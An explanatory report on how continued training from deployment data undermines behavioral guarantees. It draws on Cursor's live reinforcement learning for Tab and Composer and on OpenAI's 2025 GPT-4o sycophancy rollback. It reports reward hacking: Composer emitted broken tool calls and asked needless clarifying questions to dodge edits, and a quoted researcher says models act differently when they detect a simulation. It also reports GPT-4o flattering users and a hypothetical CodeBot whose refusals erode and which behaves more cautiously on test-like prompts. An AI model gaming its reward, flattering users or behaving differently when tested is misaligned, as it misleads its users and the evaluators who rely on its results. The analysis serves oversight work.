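# What AI providers can promise customers about models that keep learning from use

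## What is a behavioral guarantee, and how does continued learning weaken it?

A behavioral guarantee is a promise about what an AI model will or will not do, rather than about whether the service will be available. For example, a bank might want a guarantee that the model answering its customers will never invent account terms, or will do so in fewer than one in ten thousand answers. The evidence for such a promise comes from testing one particular version of the model. But some providers keep training their models after release on deployment data, which includes prompts, responses, edits, ratings and other signals from customers' use of the product. This practice, called continued learning, changes the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it), either in small updates several times a day or in large ones a few times a year. The same customers then receive the changed model, so the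 old test results describe a version they no longer use.

### How a model gets its behavior

Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts those strengths when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

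Those habits come from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a specific dataset, such as examples of the work they want from it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, may reflect human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or an automatic check, such as whether code works. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A snapshot is a checkpoint they release to customers under a fixed name.

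Providers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then deploy it. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in a comment republished by Willison (2024) that the model is a static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers load and nothing alters afterwards. Customers' conversations don't change that file. The provider may collect feedback while the model is in use, but it uses that feedback to train a separate version, which it tests before releasing as a replacement. With continued learning, the interval between replacements can shrink to hours, and customers' reactions to one checkpoint become the reward signal used to train the next.

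A product can also appear to learn without any change to its weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks up a saved note and adds it to the text that the model reads before answering. Document retrieval works the same way. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts these mechanisms by whether the learning ends up in the current conversation, in an external store that persists between conversations, or in the system's parameters. It represents the system's output as a draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, meaning its weights plus whatever it has stored or read so far. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. A memory feature changes z for one user, while a weight update to a shared model changes it for everyone.

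Changes to a retrieval system are also easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. Fazl Barez points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a provider can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The provider can go back to an older checkpoint if it kept one, but then it loses everything useful the model has learned since.

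Pacchiardi and colleagues do not apply the term "continual learning" to ordinary version releases, because those lack continuous, automatic adaptation. The distinction matters less to customers, because training on deployment data changes the model's weights in both cases.

### What a provider can promise

Providers can make several kinds of promise about a model. From easiest to hardest to keep, they run roughly as follows.

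1. Availability: the service will respond. A provider can measure this by the minute.
2. Use of data: the provider will not train on a customer's inputs, or will do so only with permission. This concerns the provider's own conduct, so ordinary internal controls can secure it, although the customer can hardly check.
3. Version: requests will go to a named snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, for instance, commits the company to leaving the weights and configuration of an existing model ID alone and to shipping any update under a new ID.
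4. Process: before the provider changes the model it will run certain tests, or give notice. It can keep this promise even when the update turns out badly.
5. Rate of misbehavior: the model will do some unwanted thing no more than so often.

Only the promise about a rate is a full behavioral guarantee. A provider controls its servers and release procedure, but it has less control over how the model responds to an input that nobody has tried before. Promises about version and process are decent substitutes, though neither commits the provider to a rate. A fixed version keeps old test results relevant, and a fixed process at least produces new results when the version changes.

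Failures of behavior are also harder to notice than outages, because a failed request produces an error code while a bad answer looks much like any other answer. When requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to fail on January 10, 2026, Anthropic's incident record, *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), ran from 14:33 to 15:41 UTC, a little over an hour. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) covers an incident in which Claude remained available but gave worse answers. Anthropic closed that incident on September 17, 2025, more than three weeks after one of the underlying faults began on August 25. According to the company's account, reported by InfoQ (2025), the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the complaints did not point to any single cause.

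### Three reasons why behavior changes

A customer who gets worse answers than last month cannot tell from the answers alone what changed. Continued learning contributes to only one of the three possible causes.

Model drift is a change in behavior on the same inputs because the provider changed the model. Continued learning can cause it, as can any other retraining. The best-known measurement is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On a list of prime numbers, the model's accuracy at recognizing them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On a mix of prime and composite numbers, it fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. The paper describes the timing and manner of OpenAI's updates as opaque, so the results show that GPT-4's behavior changed but not whether training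 on user data contributed.

In data drift, the model stays the same while the world changes. A coding assistant that finished training in January was not trained on software libraries released in March. In June it will still do as well on January's test questions, but the programmers who use it will find it less and less helpful. Much of the appeal of continued learning is that it remedies data drift. A provider that freezes its model's weights protects customers from changes in the model but leaves them exposed to data drift.

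The remaining possible source of drift is the software between the customer and the weights. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) among the parts that can change under a fixed model ID. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, but they have not always been minor. The faults of August and September 2025 all arose in this software. They included a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour and a compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Sixteen months earlier, Clinton had written that Anthropic could not see anywhere that drift could happen. This was a fair description of the weights file, but it did not account for the software around it.

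Changes to the product around a model can also change how it behaves. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had become less intelligent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that kept discarding the model's record of its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief on April 16. It had reversed all three by April 20. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no change. The company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and weeks of internal testing had found no regression from the brevity instruction. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

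A customer can partly separate these causes by saving a set of inputs and rerunning them periodically. If the answers hold steady while complaints rise, data drift is the likely explanation. If the answers shift under a fixed snapshot name, the serving software is the first thing to check. But many customers call the model through an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot, and then they can't tell new weights from new software. The model's answers also vary at random, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that either has changed.

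### The argument that evaluations expire

Barez's argument starts from the fact that an evaluation describes the model tested. When a government safety institute tests a developer's model, M, and writes a report on it, the report is useful to the public because the developer then deploys M. If the model learns from its users, they get M at first, then M′, then M″, and the report covers only M.

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot to show how the gap could open without anyone intending it. Before release, evaluators ask CodeBot for malware and it refuses. After release, its weights update whenever users accept a suggestion, reject one or make a correction. Occasionally a user objects to a refusal, explaining that the request is for authorized security testing. Many of these users are telling the truth, and they are happier when CodeBot complies. Training that rewards user satisfaction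 will therefore reinforce complying after an objection, because doing so tends to score well. Over thousands of interactions, CodeBot becomes less likely to refuse. No attacker is involved, and no single update looks like a decision to make the model less safe.

CodeBot could also get better at exploiting vulnerabilities through legitimate conversations with security researchers, which would make the test of its dangerous abilities out of date along with the test of its refusals. Or it could start to behave more cautiously when a prompt resembles a test. That would be worse for the evaluators, because rerunning the old tests would falsely reassure them.

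*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights, identifies the main drawback of learning in deployment as "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke misbehavior), integration tests and perhaps an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one specific set of weights. Chan's 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, extends the concern to alignment, because many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model.

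CodeBot is hypothetical, and Barez does not measure refusals eroding in a real product. The post also said, in January 2026, that continual learning at scale "hasn't arrived for frontier models" and was probably some way off. The mechanism does have experimental support, however. Barez notes that refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, with no barrier to protect them from later training. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old and small model, on one specialist domain after another. With a standard method, its safety score fell by 47.8 points from about 91. Mixing safety examples into the training left the score at 64.8. The paper's own method, which aims to preserve the part of the model that matters for safety, kept it at 85.2 with little loss of skill in the new domains.

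This is good evidence that a series of harmless-looking updates can weaken a model's refusals, and that the damage depends heavily on how the developer trains it. It is weaker evidence about CodeBot, because the researchers trained on specialist material rather than customer reactions, and a commercial provider would presumably notice a drop that large.

### The reply that frequent updates can still be tested

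The argument is strongest against a model whose weights change slightly with every conversation, but providers don't have to update models that way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can ship a new checkpoint every five hours and runs each one through test suites before customers get it. The deployed model is then the one that was tested, though only until the next update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay mostly about the risks, predicts that AI companies will probably release snapshots of their learning systems about as fast as they can test them thoroughly.

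This seems right, though limited, and it answers one of the standard objections. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every step of learning would be ideal, but reject it as infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately to each user. When all customers share one model, each update produces only one checkpoint to test, however many customers there are.

The interval between updates still limits how much testing a provider can do. An automated suite can finish in an hour or two, but a red team, a customer's compliance department or an outside certifier needs more time than the interval allows, so each new checkpoint has less evidence behind it than the original release. Tests can also miss small losses that add up. Suppose a suite cannot detect a drop in refusals of less than one percentage point, and each daily update lowers the refusal rate by half a point. Every update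 passes when the provider compares it with the previous day's model, but after a month the refusal rate has fallen by 15 points. Comparing each checkpoint with the original release would catch this. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model built by continual training, treats that comparison as a basic requirement, because an evaluation has to establish what changed since the starting checkpoint as well as how good the final model is. Barez's proposals include a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state.

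Barez also objects that if testing is constant, the tests may become training data, so that the model learns to pass them. A provider that trains in discrete rounds can keep its own test prompts out of the next round, but it is less able to exclude its customers' tests. If a bank checks the live product every week, the data pipeline treats it like any other user. The bank's test prompts and its reactions to the answers can be used to train the next checkpoint unless the bank has opted out of training or the provider filters out those sessions.

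## Which products learn from their customers, and how do they do it?

Cursor gives the clearest account of continued learning in a commercial product, having applied it to two models in its code editor. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Composer is an agent that takes an instruction, then reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. For both models, Cursor turns users' reactions into new weights within hours.

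Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had acquired the company. The editor became Grok Build on November 30, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's November 2026 help page, *Available models*, still lists Composer 2.5 but does not indicate whether the rapid updates continue.

It is hard to tell how many other companies do this. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual because most providers train on fixed datasets or paid labelers' work and release a new model every few months. But the technique is not hard to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source demonstration using a modified version of Continue, a free coding plugin. The plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another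 edit or ten seconds pass. A newcomer would mainly lack the traffic of Cursor's Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

### How Tab learns from accepted and rejected suggestions

An autocomplete suggestion can be wrong because the model is weak, or because nobody could have known what the programmer would type next. In the second case, it is better to show nothing. In 2022, Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model to decide when to do this. The model computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

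Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model never has to report p. Training pushes it towards showing suggestions that clear the threshold and withholding the others. The production reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

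The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming users typed the same amount. Almost all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and dismiss 49 instead of 70. That's an improvement for most programmers, but it also changed how often the product responds at all, and the provider sets the threshold for showing a suggestion.

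### Why the data has to come from the current checkpoint

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The method estimates which small change to the weights would raise the average reward, using this identity:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ is the weights, J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion in that state. For each suggestion the model made, the formula multiplies the change in weights that would make that suggestion more likely by the reward, then averages the results over many suggestions.

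The average has to be taken over suggestions from the model being trained. Suppose one checkpoint often proposes whole functions and users reject them. The update makes whole functions rarer and single lines more common. The old checkpoint's log has many reactions to whole functions but few to the single lines that the new checkpoint produces, so it is a poor basis for the next update. Engineers call data from the current model "on-policy". For Tab, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

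Jackson and colleagues add in their account of Composer that stale data raises the risk of over-optimizing, or pushing a behavior past the point where more of it helps.

Cursor has to release each checkpoint to customers before it can take the next training step, so longer testing slows learning. At five hours a step, a provider could take about 1,750 steps a year, compared with 52 if each step waited for a week-long review.

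The requirement is a matter of degree, however. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that Composer 2's main training run tolerated some stale data. Simulated coding sessions often finished after the model's weights had been updated. Dzhulgakov suggests this might reduce learning by a few percent, which the team more than recovered by keeping its chips busy. But a training step in that run took five to fifteen minutes, so the data was never very old. A provider could presumably accept slower learning in return for longer tests, though Cursor has not published how much a delay of days would slow learning.

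### Composer's five-hour cycle

Most of Composer's training happens before any customer sees it. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and then ran reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The simulations reproduce a programmer's computer well but are much worse at imitating the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes plans and gets impatient. Cursor therefore also trains the model on its use by real customers, a method it calls real-time RL.

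Jackson and colleagues describe one cycle as follows.

1. Software in the editor logs how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less) from these interactions.
2. Cursor converts the reactions into rewards. Users mostly react within an hour of a suggested edit.
3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all of the model's weights and applies it.
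4. The new checkpoint goes through automated tests, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint to users of the editor's Auto setting, and logging starts again.

The batches have to be large because the signal is noisy. A programmer may delete good code after changing their mind about the feature, or keep bad code because a deadline is close. A single reaction is therefore weak evidence of the code's quality, and the training relies on this noise averaging out.

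The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives good reasons to prefer it to public benchmarks. The median task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public sets, and CursorBench's instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor also runs narrower tests, including one on how the model handles ambiguous requests. These tests are useful evidence of whether a checkpoint still codes well for people like Cursor's engineers, but they would be less useful to a hospital that maintains thirty-year-old billing software. Jackson and colleagues also do not say how large a drop in scores counts as significant.

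Cursor's Auto setting, which picks a model for each request, adds another source of change. Cursor's documentation says that the pool of models behind Auto changes over time. By default, the newer modes of Auto hide which model answered. When customers asked for a list in a forum thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, people who appeared to be Cursor staff replied that the company does not publish one. One customer complained that Auto had stopped choosing Anthropic's Opus for difficult work and now sent almost everything to Composer 2.5. The people replying would neither confirm nor deny a change without checking individual requests. An Auto user who notices a difference may therefore have received a new checkpoint of the same model or a different company's model.

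### What the Composer updates achieved

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three improved, and a random comparison among real users is a better test than a benchmark score. But the effects on quality are small. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. The post also omits the sample size, margin of error and length of the trial, so it is hard to tell how reliable a 2% change is.

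The measures also resemble the reactions the method trains on. An improvement shows the training worked as designed, but not that the code was more secure or easier to maintain a year later. The latency figure is ambiguous by itself, because a model can cut waiting time by working more efficiently or by doing less.

These results are also for an old model. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, records that Cursor removed the pages for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 in July 2026.

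### Two ways the reward went wrong

Cursor has disclosed two cases of reward hacking, where training raised the score in a way its designers did not intend. Both came from live training on Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent sends to the editor to open a file or run a command. Composer sometimes produced invalid calls that the editor could not carry out. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded these examples, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward, while a real attempt at a hard task could.

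Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. An attempt is then worth −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts at such tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so something else has to become more likely. The pipeline had deleted broken calls, so training never made them less likely, and they grew more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. With the numbers above, a broken call would now earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an attempt.

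The second hack was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it could safely put off a risky edit by asking a question. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, however many questions Composer asked. They write that without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize it, but did not publish the new formula.

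In both hacks, as in the Tab reward, the model can abstain without penalty but may be penalized if it makes an attempt. This design suits autocomplete, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. It is a mistake for an agent, even when each number in the reward looks sensible, because the user has asked for work and abstaining wastes their time.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

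Cursor concedes that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the final score can contain a mistake. But it argues that live training also makes hacks harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object. Each hack then serves as a bug report. Cursor also reasons that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

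Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there, trying tricks that earn reward. Training on real sessions removes this gap between simulation and real use, because the product is the training environment.

But that argument depends largely on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it did not. An annoyed user affects training only when the annoyance changes the score. The pipeline was discarding interactions with broken tool calls, where users had most reason to be annoyed. Users' impatience with clarifying questions evidently did not outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad edit. Cursor's monitoring caught the problem, and engineers then had to repair the reward by hand.

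Monitoring a model's behavior in simulations can also expose cheating that the score misses. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor saw the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and, at times, ignoring every tool but the terminal. Cursor introduces extra rewards when it sees behavior like this. A hack that can waste computing time in a simulation reaches paying customers in live training. Cursor has not said how many users received the affected checkpoints or for how long.

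Users also object only to what they notice and dislike. Needless questions are irritating, so someone was likely to complain eventually. But a programmer may happily accept code with a security hole, and flattery can earn good ratings, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up signal in 2025. I expect feedback from live users to help end irritating hacks sooner but to do little about pleasant ones.

Cursor's plans could make this harder to manage. As agents take on longer jobs, users will return after hours instead of minutes. Feedback will be rarer, although each reaction will concern a finished piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would give up the advantage of testing one shared checkpoint. A hundred customized models would need a hundred sets of tests, and each model would have far fewer users to reveal a problem.

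### Whose data trains the models

A setting called Privacy Mode determines whether Cursor may train on a customer's data. When it is on, neither Cursor nor the outside companies whose models it offers train on that data, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When it is off, Cursor may use the customer's code, prompts and actions in the editor to train its models. New users choose the setting at sign-up, and it is easy to choose wrong. Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident.

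Cursor's *Privacy and data* is inconsistent about which business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default. One passage says all team members do, and another says this only of Enterprise teams. Administrators on either kind of plan can lock Privacy Mode on.

OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar distinction between consumers and businesses when training on customer data. OpenAI has long trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on that whole conversation. Anthropic used to leave most consumer chats out of training. In August 2025 it announced that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training, with the setting switched on by default. For those who agreed, it extended the storage of new and resumed chats from 30 days to five years. The change covered Claude Code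 sessions on the same accounts, but not business plans or the API.

| Customer | Does the provider train on their content? | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, individual | Only with Privacy Mode off | The user |
| Cursor, Enterprise | No, by default | Administrators can lock Privacy Mode on |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Yes, by default | The user can opt out |
| OpenAI, business plans and programming interface | No, by default | The customer can opt in |
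| Claude, consumer plans since autumn 2025 | If the user leaves the switch on | The user |
| Claude, commercial terms | No, the terms bar training on customer content | The customer can agree to share data |

These settings probably also affect what the models learn. Companies with strict rules keep their data out, so Composer trains disproportionately on reactions from individuals and from firms with looser rules. For example, a bank's developers may prefer an agent that asks before touching a payment system, but if they have Privacy Mode on, that preference never enters the reward.

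Customer data from one product can help train a model intended for other kinds of work. Cursor says on its launch page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* that the model, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data capturing developers' interactions with agents. Someone who left Privacy Mode off to help improve a code editor may have helped train a general-purpose model for finance and legal work.

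### Why opting out does not keep the model the same

The promise "We do not train on your data" covers information leaving the customer, but it does not limit changes to the model the customer receives. Suppose the bank turns on Privacy Mode for every developer and lets them use Auto. None of its code reaches the training system, but other customers' reactions still do, and the bank's developers can receive the resulting checkpoint the same afternoon. While Composer was learning to ask needless questions, the bank's developers could have received more of those questions even though their own use had not contributed to the problem.

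Opting out even has a small drawback here, because the bank is still exposed to changes but no longer influences them. It's still a sensible choice for a company with confidential code, as long as nobody takes it as a promise that the product won't change.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the same separation, on a slower schedule. A business can keep all its content out of training and later move to a model that consumer chats helped train. At these two companies, though, a customer who calls models by snapshot name can test a new one before switching.

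In *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, people who appear to be staff similarly recommend that customers who want predictable behavior select a specific model instead of Auto. This stops the router from substituting another company's model, but the selected model's weights may still change. "Composer 1.5" referred to a model that went through many checkpoints, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether users who selected it by name also received the updates.

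## How has training on user feedback changed behavior in production?

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One change in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which also explains in unusual detail how the company changes a model already in use.

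### How OpenAI updated and reviewed GPT-4o

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. Developers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals: whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's behavior.

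Before release, a candidate model went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.
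- An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

### How the combined changes tipped the balance

OpenAI's April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

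Changes to a model's reward that each pass testing alone can still fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. A second new signal with the same scores as user ratings would also pass if added alone at 20%. With both added, the primary signal's share falls to 60% and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Even this small difference can make the model more flattering, because training keeps making the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely.

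These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish the real ones, and some of the changes in the update may not have been reward signals. But the same problem can arise whenever a provider tests changes one at a time and ships them together.

### Why the review did not stop the release

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they did not flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

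The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI counted thumbs ratings as evidence of success, and the update had trained the model to earn them. Users who reward flattery in the training data will probably reward it in the trial too, so flattery would have improved the metrics OpenAI was watching. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem. Composer's needless questions were easier for Cursor to detect because they reduced the share of responses containing edits, which Cursor was monitoring.

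The timing of the ratings matters too. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate advice to quit a job as soon as it appears, but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's longer account of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That seems right with hindsight, but OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they often do, blocking every such release would delay many good updates.

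### The rollout, the rollback and the API

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The sycophantic weights were in use for up to five days.

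ChatGPT users received the update automatically, but developers' exposure depended on which model name their software called. The alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` was the most likely to be affected, since Willison (2025) describes it as providing the model used in ChatGPT. It had received the previous update in March, according to OpenAI's notes as quoted in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a thread on the company's developer forum. But when the April update came out, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that it was not yet available outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's two accounts don't make clear whether the alias received the April update before the rollback.

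The name `gpt-4o` pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. Software that used that name or the snapshot's dated name should have been unaffected, but it also missed ChatGPT's recent improvements. OpenAI had planned to put the March improvements into a dated model, but a user in *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?* believed it never did. If so, developers who wanted the newer behavior had to use an alias whose underlying model kept changing.

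### What OpenAI did not establish about the cause

OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Retraining the model without the thumbs signal and measuring its sycophancy would test the signal's effect, but neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI also did not say how much sycophancy increased or what share of the reward came from ratings. Memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

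It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was, but OpenAI had probably used them in some other form before April. It had described learning from thumbs ratings as part of how it normally taught its models, and in its second account it called the April signal "additional". Willison, however, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs data this way for the first time after collecting it for years.

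OpenAI trained a model partly on deployment data, and the model became sycophantic. OpenAI, which could see how the model was trained, thought the data had contributed. The case does not show that thumbs ratings alone would have caused the sycophancy.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised several changes to its process in May 2025. The most accessible evidence of whether it made them is its *Model Release Notes*. This section covers the notes from the rollback to May 2026.

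| Promise | Evidence in the release notes |
|---|---|
| Block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the metrics look good | None either way: the notes cover models that OpenAI released |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | No test results |
| Give more weight to expert testers | No information about their role |
| Run opt-in "alpha" tests in some cases | No alpha tests listed |
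| Announce even subtle updates | Many dated entries, including small changes in tone |
| Explain known limitations | Present for some updates, missing for others |

The two promises about communication are the easiest to check. In a March 2026 entry, OpenAI told users that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe", a kind of small change it had previously left unexplained. In a June 2025 entry, it warned that ChatGPT's voice mode could occasionally drop in audio quality and, rarely, hallucinate sounds resembling advertisements. But its entries for three updates to the Instant models between February and May 2026 mentioned style improvements and listed no behavioral limitations.

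Some changes may also have reached users before OpenAI explained them. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced the reasoning time at a third setting, which it restored on February 4. The notes describe these changes under a heading dated February 4, so users may have waited more than three weeks for an explanation, unless OpenAI added to an earlier entry.

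The company quickly reversed at least one other update. In June 2025, it withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to adjust answer length, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. This is good evidence of monitoring after release. The promise to catch bad behavior before release is harder to judge, and in this case the snapshot had already reached users.

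Independent testing found less sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, than in GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants graded each reply. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behavior per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Because GPT-5 was a different model, these results can't establish which of OpenAI's changes worked or whether the new release process contributed.

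### What changed in GPT-4 during 2023

Outsiders had measured changes in ChatGPT well before the sycophancy episode. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked its scores over several months and found stable months separated by sudden jumps. On a reading test, for example, ChatGPT's score fell from 58 to 48 between March and April 2023. This pattern suggests that OpenAI was releasing new versions, though the study could not confirm it.

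Chen and colleagues removed that uncertainty by comparing named snapshots from March and June 2023. Their best-known result is that GPT-4 became worse at recognizing primes, but the updates also affected many other kinds of behavior.

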